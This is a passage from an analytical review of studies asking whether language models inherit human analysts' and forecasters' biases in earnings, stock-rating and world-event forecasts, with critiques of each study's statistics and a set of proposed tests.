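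The model's forecasts missed by 7.6% of the share price on average, compared with about 4.1% for analysts. They implied the right direction for earnings 49% of the time, which is no better than chance, while analysts got the direction right 71% of the time. About half of the press releases appeared after the model's training data ended. The gap between the model's average error and the analysts' was only slightly larger for those releases (3.8 percentage points) than for the earlier ones (3.3). Leakage of the outcomes into the training data therefore probably had little effect on the comparison.

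Some evidence suggests that the model had learned from analysts. Li and colleagues compared its three ratios or trends with the three measures, other than earnings per share, that analysts emphasized for the same company. At least two of the three matched in about 70% of cases. The overlap was greater for large companies and for companies with more analysts, and Li and colleagues think this is because the model had read more expert writing about them. But large companies also attract more attention of every kind, and an increase of one standard deviation in analyst coverage by itself was associated with only about 2% more overlap.

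A model can use the same figures as analysts without copying their optimism. The model's average error was 11.7% of the share price when none of its three measures matched the analysts' and 6.1% when all three did. Much of that difference disappears after controlling for company size, analyst coverage and the press release itself, but greater overlap is still associated with smaller errors. Learning which measures analysts use seems to have helped the model slightly.

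The model also relied on a source that analysts use, forecasts by the company's managers. It was 18 percentage points more likely to pick a sentence if it contained such a forecast, a large difference given that it picked only about 6% of all sentences. Feng and McVay found that analysts sometimes give these forecasts too much weight. If managers are too optimistic, a model and an analyst that both rely on their forecasts will make the same error, even if the model has never been given an analyst's report.

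Li and colleagues' study avoids anchoring on the consensus and limits leakage. But they report only the size of the errors, not whether the model's forecasts were too high or too low, so readers can't tell whether it inherited the experts' optimism.

A test on companies in the CSI 300, an index of 300 heavily traded Chinese shares, did report whether forecasts were too high or too low. It used a version of ChatGPT whose training data ended in September 2021. Researchers gave ChatGPT each company's name and stock code and asked for seven figures, including earnings per share, return on equity and profit growth, for the end of 2021, 2022 and 2023. They asked 35 times, averaged the answers, and compared the averages with forecasts from 582 analyst reports issued in September 2021.

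The analysts' forecasts were too high on all seven measures in both years with known results, and for most measures their optimism grew with the forecast horizon. ChatGPT's forecasts for 2021 were close to the results on five measures and slightly too low on the other two. For 2022, they were too high on five of the seven, but by less than the analysts' forecasts. In a regression that allowed for differences between companies, ChatGPT's forecasts were significantly less optimistic than the analysts' on four measures. Its forecasts of earnings per share were also less optimistic, but not significantly.

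On most measures, pass-through for 2022 was between 0 and 1. ChatGPT may have inherited part of the analysts' optimism, but there are at least two other explanations. China's lockdowns in 2022 hurt many companies in ways that few people foresaw in September 2021, which would make almost any forecaster too optimistic. ChatGPT may also have stayed close to each company's latest figures while analysts forecast growth. When the researchers left the dates out of the question, it gave the latest known values. A forecaster that mostly repeats recent results will look cautious next to optimistic analysts, whether or not it has learned from them.

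### With the consensus in the prompt

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, studied how models forecast earnings when they can see the consensus. They tested 13 language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial systems, on 45,964 quarterly reports that US companies filed between 2001 and 2024. They gave each model the managers' discussion of the quarter and the company's ranking against others that filed the same day, then had it forecast the next quarter's earnings per share.

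They made these forecasts in two ways. In the "direct" version, the model gave its own figure. In the "anchored" version, it gave an adjustment, which the researchers added to the consensus. These names are slightly misleading, because the direct prompt also included the consensus, with an instruction to use it as an anchor. The experiment therefore compares two ways of using the consensus and doesn't show what the models would have forecast without it.

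| | Direct | Anchored |
|---|---|---|
| Average position among analysts | 43.4th percentile | 54.3rd percentile |
| Forecasts inside the analysts' range | 41.1% | 59.5% |

The direct forecasts averaged the 43rd percentile of analysts' forecasts, slightly less optimistic than the typical analyst's. They varied widely, with 35% below every analyst's forecast and 24% above every analyst's. The percentile measures where the forecasts fell relative to analysts', not whether they were above or below actual earnings. Analysts' forecasts are usually a little too high one quarter ahead, so a model slightly below them could have corrected some of that bias, corrected all of it, or overcorrected.

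The rise to the 54th percentile doesn't necessarily mean the anchored forecasts were more optimistic. Wang and colleagues count the share of analysts whose forecasts are at or below the model's. The model therefore scores 100 if it exactly repeats the forecast of a company's only analyst, or a figure that all the company's analysts share. Anchoring makes such ties more common, which pushes the average up.

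Anchoring raised the average absolute error by 10.8, which is $10.80 a share if the figures are in dollars. Wang and colleagues conclude that anchoring made the forecasts more like analysts' but less accurate. But a few extreme cases probably explain the size of the increase. The prompt limited each adjustment to $3 in either direction, so an anchored forecast should miss by at most $3 more than the consensus does. For the anchored error to average at least $10.80, the consensus would have to miss by at least $7.80 on average, yet quarterly earnings in the data of van Binsbergen and colleagues averaged only about 30 cents a share.

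Either some models ignored the $3 limit, or some of the consensus figures were on a different scale from the reported earnings, as can happen after a stock split. Suppose the consensus is $1,080 too high for one filing in every 100. A model that gives its own figure can ignore it and rely on the filing, but one that can only adjust the consensus by up to $3 will miss by more than $1,000. Those misses alone would add about $10.80 to the average error. The test statistic also implies that the increase was fairly similar across the 13 models, as it would be if they all received the same faulty figures.

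The share of forecasts that were more accurate than the median analyst's, a measure that outliers barely affect, rose by only 1.2 percentage points with anchoring, well within chance. The share that beat the best analyst fell by 7.4 points, as expected, since a forecast close to the average is rarely the best one. The median error would probably show whether anchoring on analysts makes a typical forecast worse, but Wang and colleagues report only the mean. Until someone checks the median, the $10.80 is poor evidence that it does.

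Leakage is a bigger concern here than in the study by Li and colleagues, because the models' pretraining data may include many of the 2001–2024 results. Wang and colleagues hid company names and dates in only one test, in which one model ranked share returns. The earnings results can't distinguish inheritance from anchoring, because they don't include signed errors or a version that omits the consensus. They also don't test for missing information or the effects of post-training.

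### Real and false ratings

A cleaner test of anchoring changes only the analyst's opinion in the prompt. Hu and Zhao (2026) did this in *Fin-Bias* with 8,868 analyst reports on US-listed companies. Each report opens with the analyst's rating of the shares (bullish, neutral or bearish), followed by several pages of analysis. The models read each report in three versions, one with the real rating, one without the first sentence, and one with a false rating in its place. They then gave their own ratings.

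The table shows five of the models. The last column gives the upper limit on how often each model would have matched the false rating if it had ignored that rating. The false rating always differs from the analyst's, so a model that ignored the false rating could match it only in cases where the model already disagreed with the analyst.

| Model | Agreed with analyst, rating removed | Agreed with analyst, rating shown | Matched the false rating | Most it could match while ignoring it |
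|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.4% | 94.6% | 33.5% | 12.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.5% | 90.6% | 35.9% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.4% | 98.3% | 36.9% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 96.4% | 60.4% | 21.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 87.6% | 97.6% | 11.5% | 12.4% |

A single sentence stating a false rating at the top of a long report changed GPT-5's own rating in at least a fifth of cases. This is strong evidence of anchoring, because the report's analysis was unchanged. Gemma 7B showed no sign of following false ratings, although it agreed with real ones more often when it could see them. Hu and Zhao found no strong link between a model's size and how often it followed a false rating.

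The high agreement without any rating is harder to interpret, because removing one sentence can't separate several possible explanations. About 72% of the analysts' ratings were bullish and only 0.3% were bearish, so a model that always answered "bullish" would agree with analysts about 72% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that, but it was still reading the analyst's arguments, and analysts presumably choose arguments that support their ratings. It might also have reached the same view from the facts alone, or have learned in pretraining how analysts rate such companies.

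Hu and Zhao also checked the ratings against later share returns, which they classed as 30% bullish, 40% neutral and 30% bearish. Analysts were right 33% of the time, as was nearly every model that saw the analyst's rating. Removing the rating improved GPT-5's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, and also deleting every strongly opinionated sentence improved it by about another 0.6. Other models gained more, and the best reached 38%. But answering "neutral" every time would have been right 40% of the time, so neither the analysts nor the models showed much skill. That is the main reason anchoring on analysts reduced the models' accuracy so little here.

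They also fine-tuned some of the smaller models to prefer independent answers over ones that followed the analyst, and report that this reduced anchoring and improved accuracy. They generated the preferred answers by removing the analyst's opinions and giving a model the actual market outcome. The fine-tuned models learned partly from outcomes, so the improvement may not have come only from learning to ignore analysts.

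*Fin-Bias* covers share ratings, and a false rating may have a stronger effect on a model than a consensus forecast that is a few cents too high. A model forecasting earnings can also move part of the way towards the consensus, instead of having to keep or change one of three ratings. None of these studies includes the equivalent test for earnings, in which a model would see the same filing with several different consensus figures.

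### ChatGPT and DeepSeek on Chinese companies

Missing information is the only explanation that a study has tested in some detail. In *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) compared ChatGPT 4.1 with DeepSeek R1, a model from a Chinese developer, on 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Both models' training data ended in mid-2024. The models forecast each company's share price and earnings per share for the end of that year from its name and ticker alone.

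Both models' earnings forecasts were too optimistic on average. Going by the averages that Cao and colleagues report, ChatGPT forecast earnings of roughly 1.17 yuan a share and DeepSeek 0.77, while the companies earned about 0.59. ChatGPT's share price forecasts were also about 2.7 yuan too high on average. They were 2.4 yuan higher than DeepSeek's, whose average was almost right.

ChatGPT was also less accurate than DeepSeek. Its average absolute error was 12% larger for prices and a reported 68% larger for earnings. The price figure is more trustworthy. The earnings figure is hard to believe because it means that ChatGPT's average error was 1.81 yuan larger than DeepSeek's, although their forecasts differed by only 0.40 yuan on average. A few extreme cases or a difference in scale could explain this.

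Cao and colleagues think ChatGPT had missed bad news that appeared only in Chinese. Over two years, the average company had 27 articles in their Chinese news data and fewer than two in their US data. The Chinese coverage was also more negative. ChatGPT's price forecast was about 3 yuan higher than DeepSeek's when a company's bad news appeared almost entirely in Chinese media, and about 0.7 yuan lower when its good news did. A general tendency towards optimism wouldn't explain the lower forecasts.

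They then changed the information available to the models, along with several other conditions.

| Test | ChatGPT's price forecast minus DeepSeek's | ChatGPT's earnings forecast minus DeepSeek's |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | +2.42 yuan | +0.40 yuan |
| Prompt in Mandarin | +1.52 yuan | +0.25 yuan |
| GPT-5 nano in place of ChatGPT 4.1 | +1.66 yuan | +0.18 yuan |
| Both models can search the web | +0.53 yuan | +0.10 yuan |
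| Both models receive summaries of Chinese news | −0.80 yuan (not significant) | +0.02 yuan (not significant) |
| 100 invented companies with Chinese names | −0.23 yuan (not significant) | +0.08 yuan (not significant) |
| 5,844 US companies | −$0.15 (not significant) | −$0.10 (not significant) |

Adding the news closed the gap, and nearly all of the change came from ChatGPT. This is good evidence that missing information caused most of the difference between the two models. The results for the invented companies make it unlikely that post-training had taught ChatGPT to be more positive than DeepSeek about any company with a Chinese name, because even that small sample is enough to rule out a gap as large as the original one.

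In the news test, adding two years of news changed DeepSeek's average price forecast by only 0.002 yuan, with a margin of error almost as small. Cao and colleagues take this to mean that DeepSeek already had the information in the news. But the change is oddly small, because DeepSeek's answers changed somewhat even when the same question was repeated a week later (the correlation was above 0.95), and one would expect a long collection of news summaries to move the average more. A replication would be useful.

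They also argue that the Chinese news must have been absent from ChatGPT's training data. If the model had learned the news poorly, they reason, then supplying it in the prompt would have closed only part of the gap, because it would have competed with what the model had already learned. This seems too strong, since a clear statement in the prompt can easily override something the model learned poorly. Switching the prompt to Mandarin added no facts yet closed more than a third of the gap, so some of the news may have been in the training data but hard to reach from an English prompt.

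None of this explains the optimism that the two models share, because a comparison between models cancels out whatever they have in common. DeepSeek's earnings forecasts were also too high, by 0.18 yuan. Both models might have learned from optimistic analysts or become more positive in post-training, or Chinese companies might have had a worse year than anyone expected. The study doesn't compare either model with analysts on the same companies, so it provides no estimate of pass-through.

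These results are compatible with the CSI 300 test, in which ChatGPT was more cautious than human analysts, because ChatGPT can be less optimistic than analysts and still more optimistic than DeepSeek. The CSI 300 test also used an older version of ChatGPT and covered only the most heavily traded companies, which probably get more coverage in English.

#### US analysts after ChatGPT's release

Cao and colleagues also looked for this pattern in human forecasts. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, analysts at US brokerages became more optimistic about Chinese companies' earnings, relative to analysts at Chinese brokerages, by 0.4% of the share price. The shift was larger for companies whose bad news appeared mainly in Chinese media and reversed for companies whose good news appeared mainly there, as with ChatGPT's forecasts.

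The researchers call this evidence suggestive, and it is fairly weak. They don't know which analysts used ChatGPT. Anything else that made Chinese-language news harder for US analysts to follow at that time would have produced the same pattern. The control test, on US companies, found a shift of 0.26%. This wasn't statistically significant, but it isn't very different from 0.4%.

If analysts did pick up the error from ChatGPT, a later model trained on their forecasts could learn it from them, as in the retraining loop described earlier. The error would then look like inherited human bias, even though it began with a gap in the text available to ChatGPT.

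### Three models that nearly always say "Buy"

Taking the majority view of several language models may not help a user who distrusts one of them, as Zhang (2026) shows in *Unanimously Bullish*. Zhang recorded daily Buy and Sell calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. Almost all the calls were live, so leakage isn't a concern. Buys made up 98% of Claude's calls, 92% of Gemini's and 73% of DeepSeek's.

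There were 189 occasions when all three models made a call on the same stock on the same day. In calm markets, 97.0% of these were unanimous Buys, and after a fall in the market the figure was 95.6%. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96. Zhang converts this into an effective number of independent models:

$$\frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.96} \approx 1.03$$

The majority was right 59.9% of the time about the direction of the share price over the next month. The majority of three equally accurate models with independent errors would have been right 64.9% of the time.

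These figures overstate how much the models agree, because Zhang doesn't count Holds as calls and leaves out every case where at least one model answered "Hold". Sells made up 27% of DeepSeek's calls overall, but there were almost none in the cases where all three models made a call.

The unanimous "Buy" answers also make correlated errors almost inevitable. Three forecasters who always answer "Buy" are right and wrong on the same occasions, whatever their reasons. The correlation means that a vote among these models adds very little, but it doesn't show that they learned the same mistake from the same source.

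The models might not be very optimistic. Across all stocks and days in Zhang's data, prices rose over the following month 53% of the time when the market had been calm and 62% of the time when it had fallen. A model that gave every stock a 55% chance of rising would be about right on average, but it would answer "Buy" every time, like the experts in the earlier example who lean slightly towards "up".

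The models may have issued so many Buys because they were trained on reports by analysts, who rarely recommend selling. Post-training may also have made the models more positive, or these stocks may have looked attractive on the day's information. Zhang's data can't separate these causes. But analysts' influence is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because all three models were presumably trained on a great deal of analysts' writing, and DeepSeek still issued Sells about 15 times as often as Claude.

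## Language models that forecast world events

Questions about world events are a better test for inherited bias than Buy and Sell calls, because each question resolves to yes or no and forecasting websites record what a crowd expected beforehand. A question might ask whether a government will fall or a company will launch a product by a certain date. The signed error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the mean signed error is positive, the forecaster gives "yes" too much probability on average.

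The best AI systems now forecast such events about as accurately as very good human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares the ten best bots on the website Metaculus with ten of its professional forecasters. The professionals' combined forecasts were ahead by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a similar result on a different set of questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was also leading the summer Metaculus Cup as of August.

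Two equally accurate forecasters can err in the same direction or in opposite ones, so these results don't show whether bots share people's biases. In its spring tournament, Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, so the bots can't have reached that level by copying those forecasts. Most of the evidence on the direction of errors comes from weaker systems, usually a single model that answers without searching the news.

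### Three models on 568 questions

Theodor Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint* is the most direct comparison of models' errors with a crowd's. Spiro took 568 yes/no questions that Metaculus had resolved between 2019 and 2025, each with at least 20 human forecasters. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for every question based on its title and background description.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all questions | Mean squared error, 414 "clean" questions | Mean signed error, all questions |
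|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.183 | 0.242 | +11.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.161 | 0.212 | +7.1 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.182 | 0.248 | +14.0 points |
| Metaculus crowd | 0.084 | 0.100 | not reported |

Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. All three models gave "yes" too much probability and were much less accurate than the crowd.

The "clean" questions are meant to limit the effect of leakage, since the models' training data may have included many of the outcomes. Spiro dropped the 154 questions on which all three models were right with more than 95% confidence. That rule probably removes many easy questions too. The crowd, which forecast before the outcomes were known, had a mean squared error of only about 0.04 on the dropped questions. The rule also keeps every confident wrong answer, so the clean scores likely make the models look worse than they were.

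Leakage is a problem in tests like this one, though. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) tested 15 newer models on 254 questions from Manifold, a site where people bet play money. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70% of the questions that resolved before its training data ended and 44% of those that resolved afterwards. On the first 208 questions, the small models' averaged forecasts had a mean squared error 36% higher than the large commercial models'. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended, their error was only 9% higher.

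Spiro's main finding is that the three models' errors are highly correlated. The average correlation is 0.77, with 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude and about 0.75 for each of the other two pairs. Spiro concludes that the models work like a single oracle with noise added, and contrasts them with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

### Why unrelated forecasters make correlated errors

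A high correlation is what one should expect here even from forecasters who have nothing in common. Each error is a forecast minus an outcome, and the outcome is the same for both forecasters. If the forecasts are unrelated to each other and to the outcomes, the correlation between the errors is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{outcome})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{outcome}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{forecast})}$$

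Two forecasters who picked their probabilities independently at random would have errors almost as correlated as those of GPT-4o and Gemini, because both are scored against the same outcomes. If 36% of events happen, the outcomes have a variance of 0.36 × 0.64, or 0.23. Suppose each forecaster's probabilities have a variance of 0.08, which means they typically lie about 28 percentage points from their average. The correlation between the two forecasters' errors is then 0.23 / (0.23 + 0.08), or 0.74.

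Skill lowers this figure. With the same variances, two forecasters as accurate as Spiro's models but with nothing else in common would have a correlation of about 0.65. The models' correlation is 0.77, so they probably do have something else in common.

Two forecasters can make the same errors without sharing a bias. Suppose both correctly give a 70% chance to each of ten events, and seven of them happen. Each forecaster's error (forecast minus outcome) is −0.3 for the seven events that happen and +0.7 for the three that don't, so their errors are identical but average zero.

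The comparison with human forecasters doesn't help either. Almost any two people's answers to these yes/no questions would have a correlation well above 0.3, so the human figures presumably come from a different kind of task or calculation.

Subtracting one model's error from another's is more informative, because it cancels the outcome and leaves only the difference between their forecasts. Spiro's published figures imply that GPT-4o and Claude typically differed by about 25 percentage points on the same question, and that Gemini differed from each of them by about 29. These are root mean squares, which give large gaps extra weight. The two people with the hat would differ by about 40. The models are therefore more alike than strangers, but a user who asked all three would often get quite different answers.

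### Did the crowd move towards the models?

Spiro also tested whether the models had influenced people. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first forecast after February 1, 2023. The crowd's forecasts had moved slightly towards the models' (a correlation of 0.20). But the models may not have caused this, because forecasts tend to move towards the truth as news arrives, and the models had training data from years later.

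In a regression that separates the two effects, the crowd moved on average 6.1% of the way to the eventual outcome and a further 2.3% of the way to the models' forecasts. The second figure has a plausible range from −2.7% to 7.3%, so the models may have had no influence. Spiro calculates that the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed, and that a reliable test would need about 500 questions.

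The dates are a bigger problem than the sample size. The second reading comes only about two months after ChatGPT's release, and all three models tested came out in 2024 or later, so nobody could have consulted them by then. The result therefore provides very little evidence about whether people who use current models adopt the models' errors, as people did in the experiments with faces and moving dots.

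### The match by topic

The claim that the models inherited human biases is based on Spiro's third study. Spiro sorted questions into topics and compared the models' average error on each topic with the crowd's, separately for questions resolved before and after ChatGPT's release.

| Topic | Questions before / after | Models | Crowd, before | Crowd, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 / 11 | +7.9 points | +0.1 | +1.7 |
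| Geopolitics | 90 / 19 | +7.4 | +6.8 | −6.5 |
| Health | 34 / 6 | +12.1 | −1.6 | +16.8 |
| Society | 31 / 15 | +16.7 | +13.3 | +2.7 |
| Technology | 16 / 8 | +24.9 | +25.0 | −8.1 |

The models' pattern correlates at 0.87 with the crowd's pattern before ChatGPT and at −0.28 with the crowd's pattern afterwards. If people had been picking up biases from the models, the match should have grown stronger. Spiro infers that the models instead learned people's existing biases from their training data.

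Five topics are very few for a correlation. The correlation of 0.87 is just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053), and it falls to about 0.55 without the 16 early technology questions. The drop to −0.28 isn't significant either, and one of the later averages comes from only six questions.

This comparison is also affected by the fact that the models and the crowd were scored on the same outcomes. Suppose both gave each of the 16 technology questions a 45% chance, and only three of the events happened. Both would be 26 points too high, whether because of bias or chance. With so few questions per topic, chance would make the models' topic averages vary by about 6 points even if the models had the same bias on every topic, and the averages in the table vary by about 7 points.

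The models' column also appears to combine both periods, and about three quarters of the questions predate ChatGPT. The models' averages therefore share most of their outcomes with the crowd's "before" column and few with its "after" column. That alone would make them match the "before" column more closely.

The technology result is harder to dismiss, because an average error of 25 points is probably too large to be luck alone. People may really have expected too much of technology, and the models apparently did too. But the models could have reached similar forecasts by reading the same enthusiastic news as the crowd, or by reading the crowd's published forecasts, so these data can't establish Spiro's inference, though it may be right.

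### Optimism, or a readiness to say yes

The models' tendency to give "yes" too much probability needs an explanation of its own. *OptimismBench*, by Seonglae Cho and Adriano Koshiyama, measures something close to it without needing any outcomes. It describes 60 everyday situations, such as a student taking an exam, and asks a model in separate prompts for the chance of success and the chance of failure. The two answers should add up to 100%. The score is the amount by which they exceed it:

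$$\text{score} = P(\text{success}) + P(\text{failure}) - 100$$

Cho and Koshiyama call a positive score optimism. Of 16 models from eight companies, 14 had positive scores, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7).

"Optimism" is a doubtful name for this score, because swapping the success and failure forecasts leaves it unchanged. GPT-5.4-mini scored +13.1 by giving success an average chance of about 57% and failure about 56%, which looks more like a tendency to favor whatever outcome the question proposes than optimism. Sonnet 4.6 gave success 43% and failure 49%, so it leaned against the proposed outcome in both cases, more strongly for success.

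For forecasting, measuring this readiness is arguably more useful than measuring optimism. The true chances of success and failure add up to 100%, so half the score equals the model's mean signed error over the two wordings, whatever those chances are. GPT-5.4's score of +10.0 means its probabilities were 5 points too high on average.

The error appeared only when a model had to estimate a probability. When the description stated the probability, every model repeated it correctly. Warning GPT-5.4 about optimism lowered its estimates by 3.6 points but didn't change the sign of its score. The language of the question mattered much less than the choice of model.

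Liu and Kirshner (2024), in *The Futures Too Bright*, come closer to measuring optimism in the ordinary sense. They found that GPT-4's forecasts about what would happen to individual people were too positive. The bias shrank when they presented the same task and data as about something other than people. Missing information can't explain that difference, because the information was identical. Their other tests suggest that the bias comes partly from GPT-4 building a positive story out of written descriptions. It could have learned this from the way people write about each other or from post-training that rewards kindness, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

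### Before and after post-training

For some open models, developers publish both the base version, which has only been pretrained, and the chat version made from it. *OptimismBench* compares the two to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. Any difference in score must come from post-training. The table shows six of the eleven pairs.

| Model | Base version's score | Chat version's score |
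|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 |

Post-training lowered the score in all five Qwen pairs and raised it in all four Llama pairs. The changes are large. Llama's scores rose by 15 to 41 points, which corresponds to a shift of roughly 8 to 20 points in the average probability. This is good evidence that post-training can create or remove a lean towards "yes".

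It is weaker evidence about which kind of post-training does so. Nine of the pairs come from two developers, and models from the same developer probably went through similar training. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Llama's training rewarded helpfulness and Qwen's put more weight on truthfulness. The two larger Llama base models also gave usable answers only about 60% of the time.

The base versions' scores don't isolate the effect of pretraining text either. Scores for Qwen3's base models range from −12.4 to +16.1 depending on size, although the models were presumably trained on much the same text. A small base model may just be bad at answering questions about probability. The benchmark also has no human baseline, so it can't show whether any of these scores resembles a human bias.

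### Hedging towards 50%

Language models can also make forecasts that are too close to 50%. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater in which several AI agents search the news and forecast independently, and a supervising agent then looks into their disagreements. The developers noticed that the models hedged, for example by answering 60% when the evidence supported 85%, or 95% when an event was certain.

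Changing the prompt did little to fix this, so they corrected the final probability $p$ with a formula:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \sqrt{3}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Multiplying a forecast's log odds by √3 turns 60% into 67%, 85% into 95% and 20% into 8%, and leaves 50% unchanged. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, this reduced the mean squared error of the averaged forecasts from 0.114 to 0.108. The developers took √3 from earlier theoretical work to avoid fitting the value to the test questions. A value they fitted to an older set of questions reduced the error only to 0.110.

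Alur and colleagues suspect that the hedging comes from post-training, but they didn't compare base and chat versions. One of their results points to another cause. Superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record) haven't been through post-training, but the multiplier that would most improve their forecasts was 1.72, almost exactly √3.

Averaging could explain both. Suppose five agents find a decisive news report and say 95%, while five others miss it and say 55%. The average is 75%, although anyone with all the information would say 95%. The same happens when people with different information pool their forecasts. Researchers could easily mistake this for inherited bias, because the system and the human group would hedge by the same amount even if neither had copied the other.

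The correction also depends on the system having good information. On Douven's 94 clean questions, which models answered without searching, the average of all 15 models' forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.313, worse than answering 50% every time. A method of averaging that gives more extreme probabilities did worse still, so these forecasts were already too confident. In a small live test by Alur and colleagues on 64 questions, their system's error was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. Applying the √3 formula to a model without access to news would probably make its forecasts worse.

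### What a model adds to the market price

If a model had merely absorbed the errors of human forecasters, combining its forecasts with theirs would not improve accuracy. Alur and colleagues tested whether combining helps, using 1,610 forecasts on 322 heavily traded prediction market questions. They blocked their system from visiting prediction market sites, then looked for the combination of its forecast and the market price that had the smallest squared error.

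| Questions | System alone | Market alone | Mixture | Weight on the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily traded markets (1,610 forecasts) | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.33 |
| ForecastBench market questions (76) | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.87 |

On the heavily traded questions, the system was less accurate than the market, but combining the two was more accurate than the market alone, so the system's forecasts must have reflected some information or judgment that the price didn't. On the ForecastBench questions, adding the market price didn't improve the system's forecasts, but with only 76 questions, the best weight on the system could be anywhere from 0.42 to 1.

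These figures also show that forecasts with highly correlated errors can still differ widely and be worth combining. The scores in the first row imply a correlation of roughly 0.8 between the system's errors and the market's, slightly above the average among Spiro's three models. Yet the system's and the market's forecasts typically differed by about 21 percentage points, and combining them helped.

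The test can't rule out a bias common to the system and the market. The weights add up to 1 and the mixture has no intercept, so if both forecasts are 5 points too high on average, the mixture will be too.

### Where the lean towards "yes" comes from

In Spiro's topic table, weighted by the number of questions per topic, the models' forecasts were 11.6 points too high on average and the crowd's were 5.4 points too high. That gives a rough pass-through of 2.1. Luck in how the questions resolved can't explain the gap of about 6 points, because the outcomes cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. Even if the models inherited all of the crowd's bias, something else must have added to it.

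Missing news is an unlikely source of the extra lean. A forecaster who knows no current events but knows that 36% of such questions resolve to yes could answer 36% every time and have no bias on average. Missing news makes forecasts less accurate, but it biases them on average only if the missed news mostly pointed in one direction, as it may have for the Chinese companies whose bad news ChatGPT had missed.

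Hedging could account for much of the gap. If 36% of events happen, a model that moves every forecast a third of the way towards 50% will be almost 5 points too high on average. Post-training could also account for it, since the changes in the Llama models were larger than the whole gap. But the developers of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini don't publish base versions, so nobody outside those companies can run the same comparison on these models.

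The case for pretraining text is the least tested of the three. Models plausibly learn people's expectations from what people write, and the results on the technology questions fit that idea. But none of these studies changed the text a model learned from and then measured its forecasts. The results for the Qwen and Llama models suggest that post-training could hide or reverse what a model learned from that text.

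A model's bias can also change from one version to the next. Forecasts from the Claude Sonnet model in Spiro's study were 7 points too high on Metaculus questions, while Sonnet 4.6's were about 4 points too low on the *OptimismBench* scenarios. The two question sets are very different, so the change in model may not explain the whole difference, but a correction fitted to one version could well be wrong for the next.

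## How to test whether a forecaster has inherited a bias

A model's forecasts may be too high because it copied the experts it was trained on, because it made the same mistake independently, or because the outcomes happened to be low by chance. No single test can separate these explanations, but running five tests in order can narrow them down considerably.

All the tests below use the same invented example. A software company sells a language model that forecasts earnings per share one year ahead. It trained the model on company reports, using analysts' forecasts as labels for half of the examples and reported earnings for the other half. When a customer asks for a forecast, the software adds the analysts' current consensus to the prompt. A tester who doesn't know about the training labels or the added consensus records the model's forecasts for 1,600 companies, half of them fast-growing.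 Reported earnings later average $2.00 a share, compared with $2.12 for the consensus and $2.09 for the model's forecasts.

| Test | What it needs | Can an outsider run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed error on new cases | Dated forecasts from the model and the experts | Yes |
| Regression on the experts' past bias | An archive of old expert forecasts and outcomes | Yes |
| Twin models | Access to training | Only if the model's weights are public |
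| Shifted expert forecasts | Control over the prompt | Yes, if the user can supply the consensus |
| Removed inputs | Control over the prompt | Yes, on the same condition |

### Signed error on new cases

The tester records the model's and the analysts' forecasts in advance, then averages the signed errors of each set after the outcomes are known. Pass-through is the model's average error divided by the analysts'. For example, if the model averages 9 cents too high and the analysts average 12 cents too high, pass-through is 0.75.

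Both forecasts must date from the same day, because analysts' optimism shrinks as the announcement approaches. Douven handled this by comparing each model with the last market price before the model's training data ended. If nobody had placed a bet by then, Douven used the market's opening probability, which is 50% unless the market's creator changes it. A test for inherited bias should leave such questions out, because the opening probability isn't a crowd forecast.

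The number of cases needed depends on the size of the bias $b$ and the standard deviation of the errors $\sigma$:

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{b}\right)^2$$

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a real bias. Errors on yes/no questions might have a standard deviation of 0.4, in which case detecting a bias of 5 percentage points takes (2.8 × 0.4 / 0.05)², or about 500 independent questions. With 100 questions, the test would reliably detect only biases of 11 points or more.

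Bias in earnings forecasts can be easier or much harder to detect, depending on its size. In the data of van Binsbergen and colleagues, analysts' one-year errors had a standard deviation of about 81 cents. About 220 independent companies would be enough to detect the analysts' bias of 15.4 cents, but it would take roughly 7,000 to detect a bias of 2.7 cents, the average error of the researchers' model.

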